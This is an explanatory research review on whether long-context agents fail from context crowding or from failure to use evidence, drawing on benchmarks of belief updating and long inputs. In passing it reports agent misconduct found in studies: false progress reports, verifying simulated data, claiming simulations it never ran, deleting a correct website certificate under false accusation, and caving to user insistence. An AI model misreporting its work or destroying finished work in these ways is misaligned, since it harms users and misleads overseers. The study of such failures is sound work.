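# Telling Context Crowding from Failure to Use Evidence in Long-Context Language-Model Agents

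## Why can the same mistake have two different causes?

A language model is a program that continues the text it is given. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a test, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text so that it can choose the next action. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. A turn is one action or message by the model and the observation or reply that follows.

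The model retains nothing from one turn to the next. Each time it must act, the software around it, called the harness, sends it the instructions again along with the earlier turns, called the history. The harness also runs the tools and decides what history the model sees, so a test of an agent is always a test of harness and model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), a single coding session routinely runs to well over a hundred turns and millions of tokens. When the history outgrows the window, the harness has to shorten it.

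Suppose an agent is trying to find out why a web service refuses connections. At turn 4 it reads a configuration file, notices an odd setting and decides that the file is causing the fault. It spends about thirty-five turns changing settings, restarting the service and reading logs. At turn 40 it runs a test that lists every file the service loads. The configuration file is not on the list, so it can't be causing the fault. At turn 41 the agent edits the file again.

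The test result is direct contrary evidence, meaning it contradicts the agent's belief without a long chain of inference. A belief here is what the agent treats as true, judging by its statements, actions or internal activity. Why did the agent not act on the result?

The history may have caused the mistake. By turn 41 the input holds forty turns of logs, edits and the agent's own remarks about the file, with one relevant result among them. Given the same result in a short input, the model would have dropped the file. This is context crowding, in which a model uses a piece of information less well because of the amount, position or content of the other material in its input. The history may instead have had no effect, and the model would have edited the file as readily after five turns as after forty. This is an evidence-integration failure, in which the agent does not revise a belief as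 the evidence warrants, although the evidence is in the input, legible and not crowded out.

### Other names in use

Neither "context crowding" nor "failure to use evidence" is a settled term, and the other terms in the literature do not match the two causes exactly. "Context rot" is the closest to crowding. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on simple tasks and found that they became less reliable as the input grew longer, even when the difficulty stayed the same. Writers on agents have since used the term for the decline they see in long sessions.

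"Belief inertia" sounds like a failure to use evidence, but context crowding could also explain it. The term comes from *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents doing household tasks in a text simulation. One agent sees a knife on a countertop and then reasons that it still needs to find a knife. The researchers collected 100 such cases and asked the model a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact before the action, after the action, and after the result came back. The agents formed a strong wrong belief when they acted, and the result shifted it only slightly. This doesn't rule out crowding, because the agents had their whole history in the input at every stage. Adding a correct description of the situation at the end of the history raised success rates, as one would expect under either cause.

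"Contextual inertia" is an even more mixed case. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models that solve a problem when all the information arrives in one message, but hold on to their earlier reasoning when the same information arrives over several. The paper traces at least 70% of the errors in such conversations to the model's earlier responses. This looks like crowding by content, but the model had no earlier answer to give up in the one-message version, so its success there doesn't show that it would revise a belief in a short context.

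### Repair, trust and overlap

An engineer who blames the mistake on a long history will shorten the history. Anthropic describes several ways to do this. The model can summarise the history and continue from the summary (compaction), store notes outside the context window, or use sub-agents that each start with a clean context. These methods probably won't fix an agent that also ignores the test result in a short input, though a summary might happen to state the result more clearly.

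Compressing an agent's history can do harm. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents working with their history unchanged, compressed or padded, on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the unchanged history and by half with the compressed one. Padding also lowered success but did not significantly change the rate of decline. If crowding had caused the decline, compression should have slowed it.

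The cause also affects which of an agent's conclusions to trust. If the cause is crowding, the agent may still be reliable in short sessions, and a user can restart it before the history grows long. But a short test before deployment will overstate how well the model does in long sessions. A failure to use evidence should show up in the short test. If it does, a diagnosis the agent reached in ten turns deserves as much suspicion as one it reached in a hundred.

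Both causes can affect the same agent. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that models tend to imitate their own previous responses, as if these were examples to follow, and that this tendency is stronger when the same state comes with a longer context. An agent that is mildly reluctant to abandon its first diagnosis could therefore become much more reluctant after thirty-five turns on the same file.

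Suppose the model mistakenly goes back to the configuration file in 20 of 100 trials with a short input, and in 50 of 100 with the full history. If the history never prevents an error, it accounts for 30 of those 50 errors, and the other 20 would have happened anyway. The record of a single failed trial may not show whether the history caused the error.

### What transcripts leave open

Reading the complete record of a run, called a transcript, trace or trajectory, does not help much in explaining what went wrong at turn 41. Under either cause, the agent might write that the configuration still looks wrong and that it will try another value. Even if it acknowledged the test result and edited the file anyway, that would rule out a plain oversight, but everything it had already written about the file could still have influenced the edit.

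*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this ambiguity. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations in the record showed evidence of the mistake. Even after following every step, a reader can't tell whether the accumulating "still waiting" reports kept the agent waiting or whether it would have waited anyway with a short history.

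Better labels would not show which cause produced a mistake. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures into ten types. One of them, "Context Miss", covers an agent that overlooks relevant information from its history. The mistake at turn 41 fits that label whichever cause produced it. Even these labels are hard to assign. When the researchers simply gave models the transcripts and asked for a diagnosis, the best model they tried, GPT-5.1, was right 18.15% of the time on their attribution data.

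Two studies in 2026 counted unused evidence in transcripts, and readers may take their figures as proof that agents cannot revise their beliefs. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to working out the structure of an unknown compound. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. The paper reports that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief in response to a refutation in 26%.

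Those two percentages describe a sample of 626 traces, all from one of the study's two harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated them. It labelled the steps of each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, and then drew links between them. A trace counted towards the 68% if it contained evidence that the agent collected and never used. The rates differed a good deal between models:

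| Model | Evidence never used | Contradiction left unresolved | Belief revised after refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 23% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 24% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 8% | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left evidence unused in the most traces, even though it also revised its beliefs most often. This is probably because one unused observation is enough for a trace to count, and Claude tended to make more tool calls than the other models, so it had more observations to leave unused. The unused-evidence count therefore probably doesn't measure stubbornness. The evidence also doesn't have to contradict anything. In one published example, the agent obtains a list of 20 candidate molecules that includes the correct one, then guesses at structures without consulting the list.

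The middle column more closely resembles turn 41. In the published example, an agent believes that its unknown compound is a particular isopropyl ester. It simulates the ester's spectrum and finds a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum has a signal from three. It writes "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Two messages later, it attributes the discrepancy to errors in the simulation and submits the isopropyl ester as its answer.

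Three experts checked 25 of the traces and agreed with the annotating model's output 95.7% of the time. This supports the labels and links it produced, but missing links are more of a concern. The model was instructed to omit uncertain links, and it processed each trace in short overlapping stretches. If an agent used a result much later in the run, the model could have missed the connection and counted the evidence as ignored.

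Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these patterns are properties of the underlying model, because the choice of harness explained very little of the variation in task success (1.5% of the explained variance, against 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability). They may well be right, but susceptibility to crowding is also a property of the underlying model. Both harnesses also kept the same kind of history, adding each new turn to the end, so comparing them could not show how the history affected the agent. The researchers did run an experiment on the history, but it only added material, by inserting steps from earlier runs before the agent began.

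In their November 2026 study, Wang, Wen and colleagues counted cases closer to the debugging example. They checked 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems for earlier evidence that contradicted the mistaken belief or action, and found it in 68. Agents acted on the evidence in 7 of these runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. In one of those 19, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified.

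The sample included only failed runs, so it left out any that agents rescued by heeding contrary evidence. The figure of 7 out of 68 therefore doesn't measure how often agents use such evidence overall. Also, a single instance of Claude annotated each run, and the researchers have no figures for human agreement. In systems with several agents, the one that received the evidence may not have been the one that held the belief. And in 55% of the runs from one of the two main systems, the harness supplied the final answer, typically after the model provider's content filter had stopped the run, so some agents may have lost the chance to respond.

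Runs from one system had a median of 9 steps, and the scientific agents had a budget of 20 to 40 model calls. These runs are short compared with a coding session of more than a hundred turns, which makes crowding by sheer amount of text less plausible. But a single web page or log can fill much of the input, and crowding can also come from what a history contains. In the scientific study, the evidence may also have been missing from the input, because the harness cut earlier messages, except the model's own, to 100 characters when a run exceeded the context window.

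Both counts record what agents did with the history they had. To learn what the agents would have done with a shorter history, researchers would have to observe the same decision again. Neither study did this, and Wang, Wen and colleagues state that they did not re-run their agents. For the debugging agent, this would mean stopping the run just after the test and asking the model for turn 41 again, with the task, the agent's diagnosis and the test result still in the input but most of the turns in between removed. The simplest way to attempt this is truncation, which keeps only the last few turns.

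## How far should contrary evidence change an agent's mind?

Calling turn 41 a failure to revise assumes that the test result should have changed the agent's mind. How much an observation should change a belief depends on how confident the agent already was and how much it can trust the source. Bayes' rule, the standard method in probability theory for updating beliefs, combines the two.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a claim is true. When new evidence arrives:

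odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose the debugging agent is 90% sure that the configuration file is causing the fault, and a tool reports that it isn't. If the tool is right 95% of the time, whether or not the file is to blame, it would give this report 5% of the time when the file is the cause and 95% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5/95, or 1/19. The odds that the file is the cause fall from 9 to 9/19, so the agent's confidence should fall to about 32%. If the tool is right only 70% of the time, the ratio is 30/70 and confidence should fall only to about 79%, so the evidence supports continuing to suspect the file.

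Weak contradictions can add up, as these figures for an agent that starts at 90% show:

| Contrary evidence | Warranted confidence |
|---|---|
| One report from a tool that is right 70% of the time | 79% |
| Two independent reports from such tools | 62% |
| Three independent reports from such tools | 41% |
| One report from a tool that is right 95% of the time | 32% |

The reports have to be independent. Running the same flawed test three times may just produce the same error three times.

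Many tools also make one kind of error more often than another. A program that lists the files a service loads might miss 30% of them but never list a file the service doesn't load. An agent that was 90% sure the service loads a certain file should still be 73% sure after failing to find it on the list.

Even a large drop in confidence does not always call for a different action. At 32%, the configuration file could still be the most likely single cause if the other 68% is spread over half a dozen candidates, so one more quick edit might be sensible. A test that uses actions to measure beliefs therefore needs an alternative that the evidence clearly favours.

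### What makes evidence direct

An experimenter should count keeping a belief as an error only if the direct contrary evidence comes from a source of known reliability, has one clear meaning, and no other source contradicts it.

A tool's reliability matters because agents often believe tools when they shouldn't. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search, a sub-agent that summarised documents and a code executor, then altered what these tools returned. On questions the models could answer correctly without a tool, they adopted the false result 56.4% of the time with search, 26.8% with the sub-agent and 33.5% with the code executor.

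Some of this deference was reasonable. A model that gets 90% of its sums right unaided should normally defer to a code executor, and nobody had told the models that this one was faulty. But the models also adopted 12.6% of search results that made no sense, such as one naming "11" as the German chancellor. Labelling search results as unreliable reduced adoption in every model tested but did not eliminate it. Unless experimenters state the tool's accuracy, they can't tell whether an agent that rejects the tool's output is stubborn or has guessed that the accuracy is low.

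The chemistry agent blamed a mismatched spectrum on errors in its simulation, which was one possible explanation. Whether it was wrong to do so depends on how often the simulator miscounts hydrogen atoms, and the transcript alone doesn't show that. Evidence is similarly hard to judge when sources conflict. If a log shows the service opening the configuration file but the test shows that the service never loads it, the agent has to weigh the log against the test.

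### Worlds in which the right answer is known

In real debugging, nobody knows exactly how reliable a test is or how confident the agent should have been at the start. Researchers who want an exact standard build small closed worlds and set all the probabilities themselves. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds of fictional proteins. The model receives eight protein classes with their starting probabilities, six possible experiments and the distributions that govern the results. The researchers can then calculate how probable each class should be after every experiment.

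Their open task was the guessing game 20 Questions, with any animal and any yes-or-no question allowed. No outside list of correct probabilities exists for such a game, so the researchers took the model's own estimates of how well each answer fitted each animal and checked whether its overall beliefs followed from them. This tests only consistency, so a model could pass even if its estimates implied that penguins can fly. *BASIL* (2025), which studies whether models defer too much to users, also derives its standard from the model's own starting beliefs.

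All five models that Filbry and colleagues compared departed substantially from Bayes' rule in both tasks when they had to answer immediately. Three of them could also reason in text before answering, and when they did, they came close to the exact probabilities for the proteins. In a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported results from simulations it had never run. When given a Python interpreter, it wrote the simulation and came close to the reference.

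So a recent model that ignores a contradictory test result probably isn't failing at the arithmetic. However, the protein task is explicitly a probability problem, with the numbers supplied. An agent repairing a service has to notice that a line of output bears on its belief, and then estimate how far to trust that output.

### How models measure up

Models that answer without reasoning often adjust their estimates in the right direction but by the wrong amount. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and repeatedly estimates the chance that the next flip will be heads. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct estimate is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two, so seven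 heads in ten flips should give 67%. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while large ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. Showing all the flips in one message, instead of one per turn, visibly changed the smaller models' estimates, but the updates were still the wrong size, so the multi-turn format accounts for only part of the problem.

A second task in *BayesBench* tests a belief separately from its use. The model sees a person's film ratings, judges which of four types of viewer the person is, and predicts a rating for another film. The researchers scored the distance between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones from 0 (identical) to 100. Some distance was inevitable, because the Bayesian calculation used each type's full spread of ratings and the models saw only averages. The largest Llama model was better than the smallest at judging the viewer's type, with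 a distance of 45.4 compared with 61.4, but worse at predicting the rating, with a distance of 53.0 compared with 28.1.

An agent can also revise its beliefs often without responding much to the strength of the evidence. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs about an opponent's hand from Llama 3.1 70B in two-player poker. The size of the model's updates barely correlated with the size the evidence justified (about 0.06), and the updates were three to six times too large. The model also gave "trash" hands a probability of 17% when the calculated figure was 66%. Ilanyan and Jain call this belief inertia, although the model's beliefs moved too much. A model whose updates are all about the same size could look stubborn when the evidence is strong and gullible when it is weak, so a test needs evidence of more than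 one strength. These results come from one older model, though, and the calculation relies on an assumption about how the opponent bets that the model may not have shared.

Other researchers use correlation as the main score, but a correlation can't show whether every update is twice as large as it should be. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that actual and Bayesian updates correlate more strongly in larger and more capable models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that updating is roughly Bayesian early in a game but becomes less so over extended play. Crowding could cause this decline, but late rounds may also differ from early ones in other ways.

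### A test that needs no correct answer

Another method is to look for patterns in how an agent's beliefs move. The agent that is 90% sure and about to consult the 95% tool should expect an 86% chance that the tool will agree, raising its confidence to 99.4%, and a 14% chance that the tool will contradict it, lowering its confidence to 32%. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 90%, the same as its starting confidence. A rational agent can expect its confidence to change, but not to rise or fall on average. An agent is overreacting if its confident beliefs regularly weaken when data arrive, and entrenched if they regularly grow stronger.

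Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. The models chose batches of experiments over ten rounds to improve, for example, a protein or a chemical reaction. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely the tested models thought each ingredient was to be in the best recipe. The researchers checked whether earlier beliefs predicted the direction of later changes. They also compared how far the beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell as a result, since the two should match on average.

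Errors in measuring beliefs would make even a rational agent appear to overreact, because a measurement that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and confirmed on a simulated rational agent that the correction worked. All five models still overreacted, whether the prompt gave the real chemical names, generic labels or a disguised version of the task. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as they did later.

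This is good evidence against general entrenchment in these tasks, which involved little data. The method would give an agent that never changed its beliefs the same score as a perfect one. That can't explain these results, since the beliefs changed a great deal, but averaging over so many beliefs could still hide a few that an agent kept whatever the evidence.

The agents' choice of experiments was less flexible than their beliefs. They kept proposing candidates close to those already in the input, even when they stated in their reasoning that they meant to explore. For agents with a statistical tool, the researchers then removed the table of past results, so the agents could learn from the data only through the tool, and turned off the tool's filters. These agents' choices became more exploratory, with no clear change in performance. A history of past results can apparently narrow what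 an agent tries without making it less willing to revise its beliefs.

### Learning whom to trust

An agent can learn how reliable a source is from the source's record. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had teams of four agents play a series of escape games in which each agent held one part of a password. Checking a teammate's part cost a coin, and submitting a wrong password was fatal. The tested model played three of the agents, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it would be wrong. When the scripted agent was always right, four of the six models checked roughly 60–85% less than versions that remembered nothing from earlier games.

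The timing of failures mattered. When the scripted agent failed in games 1 and 2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at that agent. When the scripted agent failed in games 1 and 5, the share was 24%. An agent that simply counted failures would have been at least as suspicious in the second case. Claude made almost the same total number of checks in both cases, so the difference was in which agents it checked.

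Each condition had only ten runs, and the 24% includes the three games before the second failure, which probably lowers the figure. The agents also carried a running summary from one game to the next, so they may have weighed the failures normally but summarized them differently, recording two in a row as a judgment about the teammate and two far apart as separate incidents.

### Changing too much

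The same model can be too slow to change its answer in one setting and too quick in another. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them the answer of a fictitious adviser, much like the tool in the example above, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Yet opposing advice lowered its confidence by more than Bayes' rule warranted.

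An agent that changes its mind too readily can destroy finished work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built CAVE-Bench, 365 tasks in which an agent has correct work in front of it and then receives a false accusation about it. In one task, an infrastructure manager blames an approved website certificate for an error. The record that would settle the matter is on the certificate provider's dashboard, which the agent can't reach, but the ticket approving the certificate is in its files. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement, but removed the certificate and took the site off HTTPS. Three other models kept the certificate and asked the provider to check.

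A manager's accusation is some evidence and might justify slightly less confidence, but it doesn't justify deleting the certificate when the agent could keep the work and ask for the missing facts. Across 14 models, the share of runs that damaged the work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7% of its runs, more than half of them after it had cited the evidence in the work's favour.

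User pressure can have a similar effect. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 238 tasks in which the user's statements, the model's knowledge or the records in a database conflict. In one task, a contact has a working telephone number and an old one marked "Not in Use". GPT-5.1 correctly concluded that the old number had expired, but it abandoned that conclusion and used the number when a simulated user insisted on it. The user had repeated the request without offering new evidence, such as a statement that the number had just been reconnected. GPT-5.1 passed 62% of the tasks in the group that includes this one, but failures also include conflicts that a model never noticed, so the score doesn't show how often it gave in to the user.

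A test that rewarded only changes of mind would count both the deleted certificate and the expired number as successes. Suppose one agent drops its belief in 90% of cases with strong contrary evidence and 80% of cases with none, while another drops its belief in 70% of the cases with strong evidence and 10% of those with none. A test using only the strong cases would rank the first agent higher, even though the evidence makes little difference to what that agent does.

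CAVE-Bench has the reverse limitation. Every accusation in it is false, so an agent that never changed its work in response would have a damage rate of zero. Mao and colleagues tested a rule requiring agents to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. The rule cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2% in the two models tested, but the tasks can't show whether it also made the agents resist true accusations. Mao and colleagues note that the design could be extended to warranted accusations.

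To study crowding, an experimenter can pair each case in which the agent should change its belief with a similar case in which it should not, and run both with a short and a long history. If the long history makes the agent worse at using evidence, the difference in how often it changes its belief between the two kinds of case should shrink. A lower rate of change alone could just mean that the agent has become more reluctant to change any belief.

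## How does a long history make evidence harder to use?

The long history could interfere with the debugging agent's use of the test result in several ways. The result may sit at a point in the input that the model uses poorly, or the input may simply be too long. Other items may resemble the result. The agent may have lost track of an instruction about what to do with such a result. Lengthening a history usually changes several of these factors at once, so researchers have tried to vary them separately.

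### Position

The best-known finding about position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), which gave models a question and a set of documents, including one that contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last, and worse when it came in the middle.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, repeated the test on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from 2025, with 20 documents and 40 questions. The model answered 52.5% of the questions correctly when the right document came first and 32.5% to 40% when it was in one of the four other positions, including the last. It still did better with the document first, but showed no similar benefit with the document last. However, the gap was only five to eight questions.

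Larger models from the same year can do easy lookups equally well wherever the relevant record appears. In another of the paper's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had to find one relevant record among 300, in about 20,000 tokens. The record appeared equally often near the beginning, middle and end. When the other records concerned unrelated objects, neither model made a mistake.

Position probably doesn't explain what happened at turn 41, because the test result is the last thing the agent received. Position matters more for a result from turn 15 that the agent should still be acting on.

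### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length does harm even when a model can find everything it needs. They took short problems and put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming exercises and a simple addition task, in which the model sees the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them.

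To check that a model could find the evidence, the researchers asked it in a separate run to copy the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference from the original counted as a failure. Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the multiple-choice problems perfectly, both in their short form and with 30,000 tokens of essays added, but its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% in the short form to 39% with the essays. Mistral 7B copied the programming exercises more reliably in the long input than in the short one, yet its accuracy on them fell from 34.8% to zero.

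The paper reports losses of "13.9% to 85%", meaning percentage points. Llama's largest loss on school mathematics was 12.3 points, which is below that range. The 85-point loss came on the addition task, where Llama also got 17 points worse at copying, so trouble finding the evidence may explain part of that loss.

Du and colleagues then removed the distraction in stages. When they replaced the essays with blank space, the two models still lost 7 to 48 points at 30,000 tokens. Next, they masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question, which remained just as far apart. The losses ranged from 7.9 to 50 points. Finally, they moved the blank space to the front, so that the evidence came immediately before the question. The models still lost 7 to 20 points.

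This last arrangement is closest to turn 41, where the test result has just arrived. But 30,000 tokens of blank space is an unusual input, so the size of the loss may be different with ordinary text.

Performance generally fell less for larger commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 and gained 6.2 on school mathematics. The paper reports a 67.6-point loss for a Claude model on the multiple-choice questions, but it gives identical Claude figures for two other tasks, which suggests a copying error. The researchers did not test whether the commercial models could copy the evidence, because these models sometimes refused to do so. The claim that longer input lowers performance even when retrieval succeeds therefore rests on two small models from 2024.

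One remedy is recitation, in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence and then answers from a fresh, short prompt containing only that copy and the question. On inputs with about 26,000 tokens of essays, recitation raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about collections of documents. Recitation both restates the evidence and discards the long input, so it is unclear which of the two produced the gains.

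If an experimenter stopped the debugging agent at turn 41 and asked it which files the service loads, a correct answer wouldn't rule out crowding or show that the agent was simply unwilling to change its mind. Llama could copy out nearly every multiple-choice problem and still did much worse on them in a long input. A direct question also tells the model what to look for, while at turn 41 nothing may direct the agent to the list. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of personal agents that handle text and images, likewise treats having evidence in the input and using it as separate matters.

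### Similar but irrelevant items

Real histories, unlike blank space, are full of material that resembles the evidence. By turn 40, the debugging agent may have seen several file lists in the same format, only one of which shows what the service loads.

Ghaffari and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of how such items compete for attention, the mechanism that current language models rely on to weigh their input. As a language model produces each word, it scores the earlier parts of its input for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so one item can gain weight only if others lose it.

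The mathematical model has one decisive item, whose score S cannot exceed a fixed ceiling, and N distractors with scores Z₁ to Z_N. The decisive item's weight is:

weight = e^(S/τ) ÷ (e^(S/τ) + e^(Z₁/τ) + … + e^(Z_N/τ))

Here τ controls how much of the weight goes to the highest scores. Ghaffari and colleagues assume that the evidence helps only if its weight reaches a threshold. Below it, accuracy is no better than a base rate *a*, such as the rate from guessing.

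Suppose the threshold is one half. A single distractor that scores above the decisive item is then enough to push the weight below the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that one distractor scores below the ceiling. If the scores are independent, the probability that all N distractors do so is *p* multiplied by itself N times, which gives a limit on accuracy:

accuracy ≤ *a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*^N

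If the decisive item scores three standard deviations above the average distractor, one distractor has about a 1-in-740 chance of scoring as high. The chance that none does is 87% with 100 distractors and 26% with 1,000. The highest of 1,000 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100, even though the average distractor is no more relevant. To keep accuracy up, the decisive item needs a larger lead as distractors are added, but the increase is slow, from roughly 3.0 standard deviations for 100 distractors to 4.3 for 10,000.

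The formula makes the strong assumptions that there is only one decisive item, that its score has a fixed ceiling, that the distractors' scores come independently from the same bell curve, and that the threshold is sharp. Real models combine many attention calculations over many layers. When Ghaffari and colleagues measured attention in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B, the scores did not follow a bell curve, and with 100 distractors they were not independent. Even so, the highest scores were within about 7% of the predicted size in five of six comparisons. The formula is more useful for explaining why competitors matter than for predicting a particular model's accuracy.

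N also includes only the items that seriously compete, which may be a small part of a long input. Gemma 3 4B always found a secret code among 400 sentences of generic filler. When one of fifty distractors had the same wording as the right sentence but a different number, accuracy fell to 67%. With two such distractors, it fell to 33%. These drops are weaker support for the theory than they appear if the sentences differed only in the number, because nothing in the input would have identified the right one, and guessing would have scored 50% and 33%.

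The experiment with 300 records was a fairer test because each question had one correct answer. When every record used the same template but named a different fictional character, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 100% to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%, even though the input was not longer than with unrelated records. Claude made four errors in 36 usable answers, after more than a third of its calls had failed for technical reasons. GPT-4.1 made two errors in 60 answers, and both times it cited the correct record but gave the wrong answer.

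On harder questions, which needed evidence from two paragraphs, GPT-4.1 answered 66% of 100 correctly with 4,000 tokens of input, 65% with 32,000 and 57% with 512,000. The researchers then used a keyword filter to cut the 512,000-token input to 16 paragraphs. On questions where the filter kept both needed paragraphs, GPT-4.1 scored 71%, compared with 59.5% on the same questions with the full input. This is crowding in a model from 2025, although the filter both shortened the input and removed competing paragraphs, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

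### Fading instructions

A long history can also make an agent less likely to follow its instructions. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran scripted debugging sessions in which the model read a file of eight formatting rules at turn 2 and had to write an incident report at some turn between 5 and 25. Three of the rules required something in the report, such as the incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points.

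In sessions with no added material, Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban fell from 60% to 10%, while Gemma 4 31B always complied. Gamage ran these trials in March and April 2026, with about 30 per model at each turn tested.

The title's contrast between prohibitions and requirements is broader than the data support. Among the four models with results for each rule, compliance with the bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" never fell below 87%. Most of the decline was in compliance with the ban on bullet points and, for Mistral, the ban on code blocks. Qwen was also unreliable from the start on one requirement, a closing tag. The models' own earlier replies may have contributed to the contrast, since replies that included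 the incident number served as reminders of that requirement, while replies with bullet points set a precedent for using them again.

Suppose the debugging agent is instructed to stop editing a file once a test has ruled it out as the source of the bug. If that instruction had less influence as the history grew, the agent could accept the test result and still edit the file. An observer might then think the agent had refused to revise its belief.

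### Agents with more to read

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, tested agents on tasks whose instructions stay the same while the amount of information in the environment grows. In one task, the agent gathers details of final exams from a course website and emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. The researchers add courses, announcements and emails until the material to be read reaches a set length. Fifteen tasks with five variants each give 75 runs per length. All the models below date from late 2025:

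| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Some of the failures look like crowding. For example, one agent read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. But a larger environment also means more work. Another agent, which had to search a shop with more than 200 products, stopped after looking at the first 100. The harness also cut the earliest part of any input that exceeded a model's context window, so some agents may have lost evidence they had already read.

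Zeng and colleagues also tried ways of keeping material out of the input, at the 128,000-token setting. Deleting old tool results raised success by only 1 to 3 points in the three models tested. However, for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, deletion began at 200,000 tokens, more than their average run used, so it probably never took effect in many runs. Letting the agents process tool results with code, so that only the final output entered the input, raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 49.3% and Gemini's from 21.3% to 30.7%. Reduced crowding may account for only part of this gain, because code also goes through long lists more reliably than an agent working page by page.

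Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, lengthened the history without adding to the work. They split tasks on live websites into two parts and inserted records of unrelated tasks between the parts. An agent might first look for hotels near an airport, and later have to find restaurants near the same airport without being told again which airport it was. The tests included o4-mini and GPT-4.1, both released in April 2025. With nothing inserted, o4-mini completed 46.2% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 44.4%. With a history of 150,000 tokens, o4-mini completed 21.2% and GPT-4.1 completed 2.7%.

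Performance dropped sharply as soon as the researchers inserted unrelated tasks. These tasks also left the agent on the website of the last one, so part of the drop may come from having to navigate back.

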